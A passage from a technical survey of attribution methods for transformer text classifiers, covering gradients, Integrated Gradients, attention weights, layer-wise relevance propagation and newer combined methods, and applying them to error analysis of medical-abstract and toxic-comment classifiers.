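∂f/∂n = 3b and ∂f/∂b = −2 + 3n

For the whole text, where n and b are both 1, the gradient is 3 for "not" and 1 for "bad".

A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0. A classifier's output can level off in the same way when a comment contains more than enough evidence for its label. In "You idiot, you moron", slightly weakening one insult may barely change the output, so gradients can miss both insults, just as occlusion can.

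Near-certain probabilities cause the same problem for gradients as for occlusion. With two labels, the gradient of a probability p is the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 1.

### Input × Gradient

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. In a linear model, the gradient of a feature is its weight, and developers usually multiply the weight by the feature's value to see what it added to the score. Input × Gradient does the same for a neural network. For token i, whose embedding consists of the numbers eᵢⱼ, the score is

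aᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂eᵢⱼ

Input × Gradient estimates how far the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the output kept changing at its current rate. It is therefore a fast approximation to a form of occlusion that replaces embeddings with zeros. On "not bad", both inputs are 1, so the scores are 3 and 1, the same as occlusion's.

The sum over j keeps the sign of a token's effect. Suppose each embedding had two numbers, and the products were +3 and −1 for "sick" and +1 and −3 for "goal". The sums are +2 and −2, so "sick" pushes the comment towards "toxic" and "goal" pushes it away. Some researchers instead take the norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The norm is about 3.2 for both words, so it doesn't distinguish them. A developer investigating a wrong label needs the sign, because words that support the wrong label call for a different response from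 words that the classifier correctly counted against it.

Input × Gradient is often unreliable on large transformers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to "gradient shattering", in which a deep network's gradients become so erratic that the scores are mostly noise. In the paper's tests on film reviews, Input × Gradient did only slightly better than random scores.

### Integrated Gradients

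Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a path from a baseline to the input, so it also picks up changes that happened before the output went flat. For a baseline x′ and an input x, the score of part i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the ReLU example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

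For "not bad" with the empty text as the baseline, both n and b equal α along the path. The gradient for "not" is then 3α, which averages 1.5, and the gradient for "bad" is −2 + 3α, which averages −0.5. These are the Shapley values, and they add up in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness holds because integrated gradients adds up all the small changes in the model's output between the baseline and the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning. For example, a score of −0.5 means that a feature contributes −0.5 to the known total change in output.

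Software can't evaluate the integral exactly for a transformer, so it averages the gradient over a number of steps. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, use 50 steps, at α = 1/50, 2/50 and so on up to 1. On "not bad", this would give scores of 1.53 and −0.47, which add up to 1.06 instead of 1. Checking this gap takes almost no extra computation. If the scores of a real text miss their known total by a lot, the developer should increase the number of steps.

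#### The baseline

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between a text and its baseline, so changing the baseline can change every score. A word that the text and the baseline share always scores zero. For example, if the baseline for "not bad" is "bad" instead of the empty text, only "not" changes along the path, so "not" gets 3 and "bad" gets 0. These scores correctly explain why "not bad" is more positive than "bad".

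For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using an embedding of all zeros as the baseline and checking that the classifier's output for it is close to zero. That isn't possible for every label when the outputs are probabilities, since they add up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.82 for the football comment and 0.70 for the baseline. The word scores then add up to only 0.12. Most of the problem is that the classifier already gives "toxic" a high probability on the baseline, which the word scores don't show. Running the classifier on the baseline first would reveal this.

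Another problem is that most points on the path between a zero embedding and the embedding of "sick" don't correspond to any word, which raises the same objection as deleting words does. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes a variant called UDIG that follows a curved path closer to real word embeddings. According to the notes, it does better than the standard method on sentiment and question answering.

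#### Why the toy scores match

On "not bad", each gradient method gives exactly the same scores as a method that needs only outputs.

| What the scores measure | Using outputs only | Using gradients | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss if this word alone disappeared | Occlusion | Input × Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| The word's share of the total | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 |

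The match is exact because the score is linear in each switch. With b fixed, f changes at a constant rate as n goes from 0 to 1, so the gradient at n = 1 equals the whole change. The same is true of longer texts if the score only adds and multiplies switches. For a classifier that outputs 1 only when three particular words are all present, the gradient for each word along the path is α², which averages to 1/3, the word's Shapley value.

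Transformers are not linear in this way. Consider a second classifier with the score

g = −2b + 3n²b

It gives the same output as f on all four texts, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. Occlusion and Shapley values therefore don't change. But Input × Gradient now gives 6 and 1, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 and −1. The gradient methods give different results because they depend on the classifier's behaviour between 0 ("not" is absent) and 1 ("not" is present), where no real text exists.

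Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half the credit. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

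Occlusion and Integrated Gradients can disagree about a text and both be right, because they measure different things. In the toy example, occlusion gives "bad" +1 and Integrated Gradients gives it −0.5. When they disagree about a real text, trusting Integrated Gradients because it uses the model's internals can therefore be a mistake. A fairer check would compare occlusion with Input × Gradient, or Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. If the methods within either pair disagree, the likely causes are a strongly curved classifier, a different way of removing words, or too few steps or samples.

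### Attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation for free, since the classifier computes them anyway. A head computes a query vector q for the position that is reading and a key vector k and a value vector v for each position it can read from. The weight from position i to position j is

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 weights from the classification token to "sick". The simplest attribution method averages the 12 in the last layer. By then, however, the vector at "sick" also carries information from other words. Attention rollout tries to account for this by multiplying the weights of successive layers together, with an allowance for the part of each vector that skips the attention step.

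The main problem with attention weights is that they show how much a head reads from each position but not what it does with the information. Suppose a head gives "sick" a weight of 0.7 and "goal" a weight of 0.3. At a weight of 1, the value vector of "sick" would add 2 to the "toxic" logit, and that of "goal" would subtract 1. The head's contribution is therefore 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. The weights alone don't show that "goal" lowers the logit, and they would be the same if later layers made no use of the information from "sick".

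Attention weights also don't depend on which label the developer asks about. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) ranked the tokens of each text once for the predicted label and once for another label, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. For raw attention and rollout, the correlation was 1.00 on all four main datasets, meaning that the rankings were identical. A developer therefore can't use these scores to find out why a classifier preferred one label to another.

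#### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against reading attention weights as explanations. They found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance across a range of language tasks, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. If a model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, its actual attention seems a poor explanation of that answer.

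Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation can be one plausible account among several, the existence of others doesn't refute it. They also argued that a fair test has to take the rest of the model into account, because attention weights and the model's other parameters develop together during training. Swapping in new attention weights after training shows that the output can stay the same, but not that training would have produced those weights.

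"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones to see whether the task needs attention at all. The second measures how much the weights vary between training runs. The third gives the learned weights to a simpler model and checks whether they help it. The fourth trains a whole model to reach similar predictions with different attention. These alternative weights did poorly when passed to the simpler model, which suggests that the original weights contained useful information about the words.

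Both papers focused on recurrent networks, an older design that typically had a single attention layer. The simple reading of attention is harder to defend for transformers, which have many heads and do much of their computation outside attention. But the weights still carry some information. Han and colleagues removed the top-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarised how far the predicted label's probability fell in a single score. On Amazon reviews, the score was 0.424 when they removed the tokens with the most attention first and 0.133 when they removed those with the least attention first.

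Most recent work therefore uses attention as one part of an explanation. Mersha and Kalita, for example, build attention into their method but state that it isn't a faithful explanation by itself. This seems right, because attention shows which positions a head reads from, but a developer needs something else to find out whether that information affected the label.

### Attention × Gradient

A simple way to add the missing information is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that weight:

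Aᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂Aᵢⱼ

In the example above, the gradients are 2 for "sick" and −1 for "goal", so the scores are 1.4 and −0.3. They now have signs, depend on the label and add up to the head's contribution of 1.1. But they don't show exactly what removing "sick" would do. Attention weights always sum to 1, so without "sick", "goal" would receive all the attention. The head's contribution would fall from 1.1 to −1, a drop of 2.1 instead of 1.4.

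In the deletion test by Han and colleagues, Attention × Gradient evidently found the important words but ranked them lowest. On the four main datasets, it scored poorly, between 0.045 and 0.109, when the test removed its top-ranked tokens first, but between 0.660 and 0.709 when the test removed its lowest-ranked tokens first. Reversing the sign of every token's score would make it about as good as the new method the paper proposes, which scored between 0.654 and 0.738.

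The most likely reason is a sign error. A developer can easily introduce one by using the gradient of the training loss, which falls when the correct label's score rises. Before relying on any gradient-based tool, a developer should remove a few of the words it ranks highest and check that the label's score falls.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of those shares among the neurons of the next layer down, until it reaches the embeddings. It was originally a method for finding which pixels mattered to an image classifier. The basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed:

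Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, wⱼᵢxᵢ is what input i added to it, zⱼ is the neuron's total, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 4, they receive 6 and −2, which still add up to 4. The relevance in each layer therefore adds up to the logit, apart from small losses to ε and to constant terms. Researchers call this property conservation.

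#### Special rules for transformers

The basic rule covers layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. It doesn't work well for three operations in transformers, and Achtibat and colleagues derived a rule for each.

An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. If "sick" contributed 1.4 through a head, 0.7 goes to its value vector and 0.7 to the attention weight. AttnLRP then traces the attention weight's 0.7 back to the words that made the head attend to "sick".

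On the way, it has to pass through the softmax that produced the weight. Even when all of its inputs are zero, a softmax over N positions outputs 1/N for each, so some of its output isn't due to any input. AttnLRP uses the rule

Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where x is the input to the softmax, s is its output and R′ is the relevance that arrives from above. A hidden constant term absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues found that most earlier versions, which forced all the relevance back onto the inputs, could produce wildly unstable numbers.

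Normalisation layers are the third problem. They rescale each vector to a standard size, so doubling the input leaves the output almost unchanged. A linear approximation at that point therefore attributes almost nothing to the input as a whole, and about 99% of the relevance disappears. Treating the scaling factor as a constant solves this by letting relevance pass straight through. CP-LRP, a 2022 method, already did this, and Achtibat and colleagues justified it mathematically.

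CP-LRP also treats the attention weights as constants. This avoids the softmax problem, but a word that matters only because it directs a head's attention to another word gets no relevance. Other early versions were less complete. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads but did not trace relevance back to the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied the special rules inside attention blocks but not in the small networks between them.

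Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on IMDB film reviews, using Llama 2 as the classifier. They replaced tokens in order of importance, once from the most important and once from the least, and measured the area between the two confidence curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, Integrated Gradients 1.23 and Input × Gradient 0.12, while random scores got −0.01. This is good evidence that the extra rules help, but it comes from a single classification dataset.

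#### Remaining objections

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier rules for transformers break conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands. This could matter for debugging. If a classifier learned that comments beginning with "@" are toxic, its prediction would depend partly on the symbol's position, which scores for the words alone would not show.

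Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2017, that LRP can give different attributions to two networks that produce the same output for every input. The objection also applies to AttnLRP's equal split. Suppose one network computes a × b × c as (a × b) × c and another computes it as a × (b × c). Splitting each product equally gives c half of the relevance in the first network and a quarter in the second. Developers therefore have a reason not to read much into small differences between scores. The objection is less serious if the aim is to trace how one network reached its answer.

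### Recent combinations

Three recent methods combine gradients, attention and internal activations, and each reportedly outperforms its predecessors. The size of the improvement is hard to judge from the headline figures.

#### Contrast-CAT

Contrast-CAT compares the activations of a text, meaning the vectors that each layer produces, with those of texts that clearly don't belong to the label. To explain why "It is very slow" counts as negative, Han and colleagues compare it with sentences such as "It is a whole lot of fun". For one reference text, the score of token i is

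Iᵢ = Σₗ α̂ᵢˡ Σⱼ [ ∂f/∂Aᵢˡ ⊙ (Aᵢˡ − Rᵢˡ) ]ⱼ

Aᵢˡ is the token's activation in layer l, Rᵢˡ is the reference text's activation at the same position, α̂ᵢˡ is the average attention the token receives, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The method resembles Input × Gradient with a real text as the baseline, applied to every layer. It uses 30 reference texts per label, and the classifier gives each of them a probability below 0.001 for that label.

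In the deletion test on BERT-base, higher scores are better:

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| AttCAT (gradients, activations and attention) | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS (masks chosen from activations) | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

All four datasets concern the sentiment of reviews. On AG News, where the task is to classify news items by topic, Contrast-CAT scored 0.434 and TIS scored 0.354.

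Much of Contrast-CAT's lead comes from a filter. The 30 references produce 30 sets of scores, and the method keeps only the sets that do best when it removes their top-ranked tokens one by one. The researchers then grade the method with almost the same test. Without the filter, its average over the four datasets falls from 0.696 to 0.556, not far above TIS's 0.534. The filter is legitimate because it doesn't use the right answer, but older methods might also improve if they could produce 30 candidates and keep the best.

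#### Learning to read attention

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to turn attention weights into word scores. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 weights from the last layer of BERT-base, two from each of the 12 heads: one from the classification token to that token and one in the other direction. It learns from texts in which the words that justify the label are marked. People marked them in one of the three datasets, and a language model did in the other two. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third.

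The test measured F1 agreement with the words that human annotators had marked. ExpNet scored 0.398 on film-review sentiment, 0.468 on ungrammatical sentences and 0.473 on hateful or offensive posts. The best older methods for these tasks scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396, respectively.

The result on ungrammatical sentences is less impressive than it looks, because ExpNet could decide how many words to mark, while the older methods had to mark 15 tokens per sentence, which is often the whole sentence. The older methods found between 88% and 100% of the right words, but with a precision of only about 0.2, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they rank words. Mihaila's figures for random marking on this task are also inconsistent, at 0.387 in one table and 0.259 in another, and the higher figure is above the score of every older method.

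A more basic problem for debugging is that Mihaila's test, the LIME-LLM comparison and ExpNet's training all reward plausibility and use only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. ExpNet's training would therefore favour highlighting "sick" in the football comment even if the real cause was "mate". ExpNet could still be useful for showing users why a correct label makes sense.

#### CA-LIG

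Mersha and Kalita's CA-LIG applies Integrated Gradients to the activations of every layer. In each layer, it multiplies the resulting token scores by the gradients of the attention weights, averages over the heads, and adds a term for the information that each position keeps from the layer before. It then multiplies the results across layers, as rollout does. Summing over the numbers in a token's vector preserves completeness within a layer, but the later rescaling and multiplication do not, so the final scores no longer add up exactly to the change in the output. *LIG* (2026) describes a related method that keeps exact totals by treating the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately.

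Mersha and Kalita tested CA-LIG on English film reviews, long discussion posts from 20Newsgroups and hate speech in Amharic. On film reviews with human-marked words, its explanations matched the annotators' markings better than those of five older methods, though the paper shows this only as curves, without exact scores. The paper's numerical deletion test covers only images, where CA-LIG scored 0.215, the next-best method 0.237 and Integrated Gradients 0.346 (lower is better). The evidence for text is therefore more about plausibility than faithfulness.

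CA-LIG adds a layer-by-layer view of token scores. For "This movie was absolutely amazing", the scores stayed low in the first four layers of BERT-base, rose to a peak at layer 8 and were highest at layer 12, where they concentrated on "absolutely" and "amazing". One example sentence doesn't establish how reliable this pattern is, but a developer could use the same view to see at which layer a classifier starts to treat "sick" as an insult.

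### Cost and code

These are the approximate numbers of passes through the classifier for a text of 20 words, counting each word as one token:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0 |
| Input × Gradient, Attention × Gradient, AttnLRP | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 21 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients (50 steps) | 50 | 50 |
| CA-LIG (12 layers, 50 steps each) | 600 | 600 |
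| LIME (default settings) | 5,000 | 0 |

Explanation methods that use a model's internals can still require a lot of computation. For a short text, occlusion needs fewer passes than Integrated Gradients, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations according to Sundararajan and colleagues. In Mihaila's timings, raw attention explained about 19 texts per second, LRP 2.9, SHAP 1.1, Integrated Gradients 0.2 and LIME 0.12. Contrast-CAT needs few gradients, but its filter could add up to 600 forward passes for 20 tokens and 30 references. On short film-review sentences, it took 2.1 seconds per text, compared with 22.7 for TIS.

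The advantage of single-pass methods grows with text length, because occlusion needs another run for every extra word. But they use more memory, since a backward pass needs the activations of all layers. Achtibat and colleagues describe a standard way to reduce memory use, which stores only some of the activations and recomputes the others in a second forward pass.

Developer time can matter more than computing time. Integrated Gradients needs no changes to the network. Attention methods need the attention weights, which many fast implementations don't store, so the developer may have to switch to a slower version of the model. ExpNet requires exactly 12 heads in the last layer and would need retraining for a model with 16. Han and colleagues could not apply TIS to GPT-2 or Llama 2, and Mersha and Kalita have not yet tried CA-LIG on models of that type.

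LRP has usually required the most programming, because every operation in the network needs a rule and a new architecture may introduce new operations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reduces this work by computing Input × Gradient with altered gradient rules for a few operations, so ordinary training software can handle most of the computation. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, provides ready-made code for LLaMA and some other models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which applies its rules to the record of basic operations that training software already keeps for computing gradients. A developer then needs rules for those basic operations and doesn't have to rewrite each new model.

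## How are explanations used on texts that were misclassified?

An explanation of one wrong label gives a developer a suspicious word, but that word may have misled the classifier only once. To find causes worth repairing, a developer can work through the errors in five steps:

1. Tabulate the true labels against the predicted ones. This table, a confusion matrix, shows which class the classifier misses most and which labels those texts receive instead.
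2. Draw a random sample of those errors, plus some correctly labelled texts for comparison.
3. For each text, explain both the predicted label and the true one, or the difference between their logits.
4. Group the errors by the words that pushed hardest towards the wrong label.
5. For each group, write down a cause that a test could prove wrong, such as "a comment signed 'gg' gets the label 'toxic' whatever else it contains".

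The size of the sample limits what the developer can conclude. If five randomly chosen errors all fit a suspected cause, that cause may still account for only 55% of all the errors (the lower limit at 95% confidence). If thirty all fit, the lower limit rises to 90%.

Some tools start with the worst errors instead of random ones. *SEAL* (2022) describes a tool that selects the texts with the highest loss, where the classifier gave the true label very little probability. It clusters them by similarity and separates false positives from false negatives. This finds obvious faults quickly but reveals little about how common they are. Analysts' expectations can also distort the grouping. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), a paper on text generation, warns that analysts who expect certain errors may overlook others.

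### Why one label beat another

The words that support the predicted label most strongly may support the true label just as much. Suppose a classifier of medical abstracts labels a text "neoplasms" (tumours) when the true label is "general", and three of its words affect the logits like this:

| Word | Effect on "neoplasms" | Effect on "general" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
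| biopsy | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| infection | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

An explanation of "neoplasms" alone would rank "patients" first, although that word did not affect which label the classifier chose. The last column highlights "biopsy" and shows that "infection" counted towards the right label, but not enough to change the result. With occlusion, Integrated Gradients or exact Shapley values, the developer can compute this column by subtracting one label's explanation from the other's.

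In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to mistakes by large language models. They found the first wrong token in an answer and a token that would have corrected it, then used AttnLRP to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the words of the prompt. In one case, the prompt banned commas but the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote one. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative score, since it was a reason not to write a comma. The score was clearly negative in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

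The most common pattern on all four of their benchmarks was that the classifier gave too little weight to relevant words. This is easy to miss because no word stands out in the explanation. Comparing the scores with those of a better model, as in the comma example, shows that the weights are too low.

Using this method, Tan and colleagues found a usable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and could not explain many of the mathematical errors. Text classification is easier in one respect, because the true label is the obvious alternative to the wrong one.

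### Pooling attributions over many texts

The simplest way to look for patterns is to count words. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (2023) describes a way to find word combinations that are common in misclassified texts and rare in the rest. If a system that answers questions about pictures mostly fails on questions containing "how" and "many", it may be bad at counting. But word counts can't show whether the classifier used those words.

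Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, pooled attributions instead. They scored each token by the norm of its gradient and kept the five highest-scoring tokens of each text. They stored each text's scores in a vector with one position for every token in the vocabulary, then scaled the vector to a standard length. Two texts whose important tokens overlap get similar vectors even if the rest of their words differ, so a standard clustering algorithm can group them.

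After checking the method on a planted shortcut, the researchers applied it to 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative. One of the five clusters had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top tokens. Its reviews contained ratings such as "4/10", which reveal the label. The cluster included half of the 245 reviews with ratings, and 98% of the reviews in it had one. When the researchers instead clustered the reviews by how strongly words were associated with labels in the data, only 12% of the reviews in the best cluster had ratings.

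This shortcut makes the classifier more accurate on these reviews, so an analysis of errors alone could easily miss it. It could cause an error on a review like "My brother gave this 2/10, but I loved it."

Ebert and colleagues also started from individual errors. Of 200 misclassified Wikipedia comments, 28 had a puzzling wrong label. For each of these, they looked up the five most similar training texts with that label. The harmless comment "fine with me . ck" was flagged as toxic, and its neighbours contained swear words broken up with punctuation, which leaves "ck" as a separate token. They found a plausible reason in 22 of the 28 cases. Using word-label statistics instead of attributions to compare texts gave a plausible reason in 20 cases, and the researchers judged the reasons themselves, so attributions may have added little here.

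The attributions were better at finding words the classifier was sensitive to. Adding one of the ten top-scoring words to a harmless comment raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for the words most closely associated with toxicity in the training data.

Pooling also loses information, because the vectors leave out word order, position and text length, and a gradient norm has no sign. The attribution method matters too, since Integrated Gradients did poorly at finding the film ratings.

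#### Comparing errors with correct predictions

Words that drive errors may also drive correct predictions. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, pooled SHAP scores for two transformers that flag biased sentences in news. In one, emotive and judgmental words dominated both the true positives and the false positives, in nearly the same proportions. Such words therefore explain the errors poorly, although they would stand out in any sample of errors. Words in this classifier also had larger scores on average in false positives than in true positives, while the other classifier showed the opposite pattern.

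These averages rest on few errors, 37 for one classifier and 12 for the other. Ghosh gives false-positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7%, but these match the share of false positives among the texts chosen for explanation. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply false-positive rates of about 8% and 3% among neutral sentences. They also imply that the classifier with fewer false positives missed about 165 biased sentences, compared with 111 for the other, so it may have fewer false positives simply because it flags fewer sentences overall.

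Lists of top words can also mislead. Several of the strongest words in the first classifier's false positives had negative scores, although the classifier was on average about 80% confident that these sentences were biased. Ghosh suggests that SHAP missed interactions between words. But SHAP scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output and the baseline, so the high confidence must come from the other words or from the baseline. A developer can find out which by checking the whole sum instead of only the top five words.

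### A medical classifier with one very weak class

The zero-shot study by Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues applies much of this procedure to a transformer, DeBERTa-v3. The model classified 5,000 medical abstracts, 1,000 from each of five classes: neoplasms, digestive diseases, nervous system diseases, cardiovascular diseases and a general class. It correctly labelled only 6% of the general abstracts and labelled 326 of them as neoplasms.

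#### Agreement between five methods

The researchers first compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion, Input × Gradient and Attention × Gradient. They took each method's 20 highest-scoring words, ignoring signs, and measured the overlap of two lists A and B with the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two word lists is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two lists of 20 words that share ten score 10/30, or 0.33.

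| Pair of methods | Neoplasms | Digestive | Nervous | Cardiovascular | General | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Input × Gradient and Attention × Gradient | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Input × Gradient and occlusion | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SHAP and Attention × Gradient | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
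| All ten pairs | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explanation methods of the same family agree with each other most, and that agreement falls where the classifier performs poorly. They suggest using low agreement as a warning that a prediction is unreliable.

The evidence for both conclusions is limited because each class has only one abstract. SHAP and LIME lead only because of their 0.53 on the cardiovascular abstract. Without that abstract, their mean is 0.26, below the 0.30 for Input × Gradient and occlusion, which belong to different families.

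The drop on the general class is also uncertain. The general abstract's mean is 0.17 (standard deviation 0.09) and the nervous system abstract's is 0.24 (standard deviation 0.11), so the ranges overlap. Three of the ten pairs of methods agreed more on the general abstract than on the nervous system one. The standard deviations describe variation between pairs of methods and do not show how much the results would differ on another abstract.

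The classifier had labelled all five abstracts correctly, including the general one, so the comparison can't show that low agreement is associated with errors. A better test would compare agreement on, say, 100 correct and 100 incorrect predictions within the same class.

In a text with 200 distinct tokens, two random lists of 20 would share 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 tokens on average by chance, which gives a Jaccard index of about 2/38, or 0.05. Even 0.17 is well above that. But methods may agree because they all tend to select content words over words like "the". Two lists drawn at random from 100 content words would share four on average and score about 0.11. The actual lists seem to have had fewer than 20 different words, since two lists of exactly 20 can't produce some of the reported values, such as 0.50. Shorter lists would lower the chance level somewhat.

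Even when explanation methods largely agree, the classifier may have used a poor reason. The only word that all five methods chose for the nervous system abstract was "flap", which seems to refer to the surgery in the study and has no special connection with neurology.

#### Five errors

For the error analysis, the researchers applied SHAP to five general abstracts that the classifier had placed elsewhere. They sorted the errors into three patterns:

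| Subject of the abstract | Predicted label | Top words | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring in kidney disease | Cardiovascular | hemodynamic, atherosclerosis, glomerular | Semantic overlap |
| Skin cells infected with a virus turning malignant | Neoplasms | malignancy, tumor, carcinoma | Lexical hypersensitivity |
| Bleeding in patients with kidney failure | Cardiovascular | pressure, blood | Semantic overlap |
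| Streptococcal sore throat | Neoplasms | it, diagnose | Loss of attribution coherence |
| Safety of outpatient lung biopsies | Neoplasms | biopsy | Lexical hypersensitivity |

Lexical hypersensitivity means that one or a few striking words dominate the prediction. Semantic overlap means that the abstract shares vocabulary with a more specific class. Loss of attribution coherence means that no medically meaningful word stands out.

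The "biopsy" case is the most useful for debugging because it suggests that the word pushes abstracts towards neoplasms whatever they are about, which a developer can test. The association makes some sense, since doctors often use lung biopsies to look for cancer. A developer could count how often the classifier chooses neoplasms for non-cancer abstracts with and without the word, then confirm the cause by replacing "biopsy" in some of them.

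The case of the infected skin cells is much less clear, because the tables list it as an error but the discussion describes the predicted label as correct. An abstract about cells turning malignant seems to fit neoplasms, so the reference label may be wrong, or both labels may be reasonable. If either is true, the word list shows no fault in the classifier, and "biopsy" is the only clear example of lexical hypersensitivity.

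A simpler possible explanation for the sore-throat case is that the scores for "it" and "diagnose" are sampling noise. SHAP estimated its scores from 1,000 altered copies of a long text, with one fixed random seed. A second run with a different seed would help to check this.

The study calls the five cases representative, but the classifier got 940 general abstracts wrong, and the researchers do not say they chose the five at random. The cases show that the patterns can occur, but they cannot be used to estimate how often.

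#### The label itself may be at fault

Word-level explanations of the abstracts can't show whether the classifier received a bad description of the general class. According to *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification* (2022), which introduced this version of the dataset, the original labels were only numbers, and its researchers added the names. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues wrote descriptions of the general class such as "systemic medical problem without a clearly dominant organ system". *MarginSel* (2025) gives "inflammation or infection" as examples of the same class, and one of its prompts allows several labels per abstract.

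A streptococcal sore throat is an infection but has an obvious location, so it fits the second description better than the first. Rewriting the five descriptions and running the classifier again would be an easy test. If recall rose far above 6%, it would be better to start repairs with the descriptions than with the word "biopsy". Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues recommend specific labels over broad ones, which makes sense whichever explanation is right.

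### Toxic comments

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 reader comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 94%, compared with the 92% it would have scored by labelling every comment harmless.

| | Predicted harmless | Predicted toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Actually harmless | 3,566 | 118 |
| Actually toxic | 120 | 196 |

Dhara and Sheth conclude that the classifier isn't biased towards flagging too much or too little, because the two kinds of error are almost equally common. But it flagged only 3% of the harmless comments, while it missed 38% of the toxic ones. A developer following step 1 of the procedure would therefore examine the missed comments first, unless false alarms were especially harmful.

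In correctly flagged comments, SHAP gave high scores to open insults. In false positives, it sometimes singled out one swear word or political term that wasn't abusive in context, as in a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". Integrated Gradients spread its scores over more words. For false negatives, the study reports weak, scattered attributions, which it explains as the classifier missing indirect toxicity.

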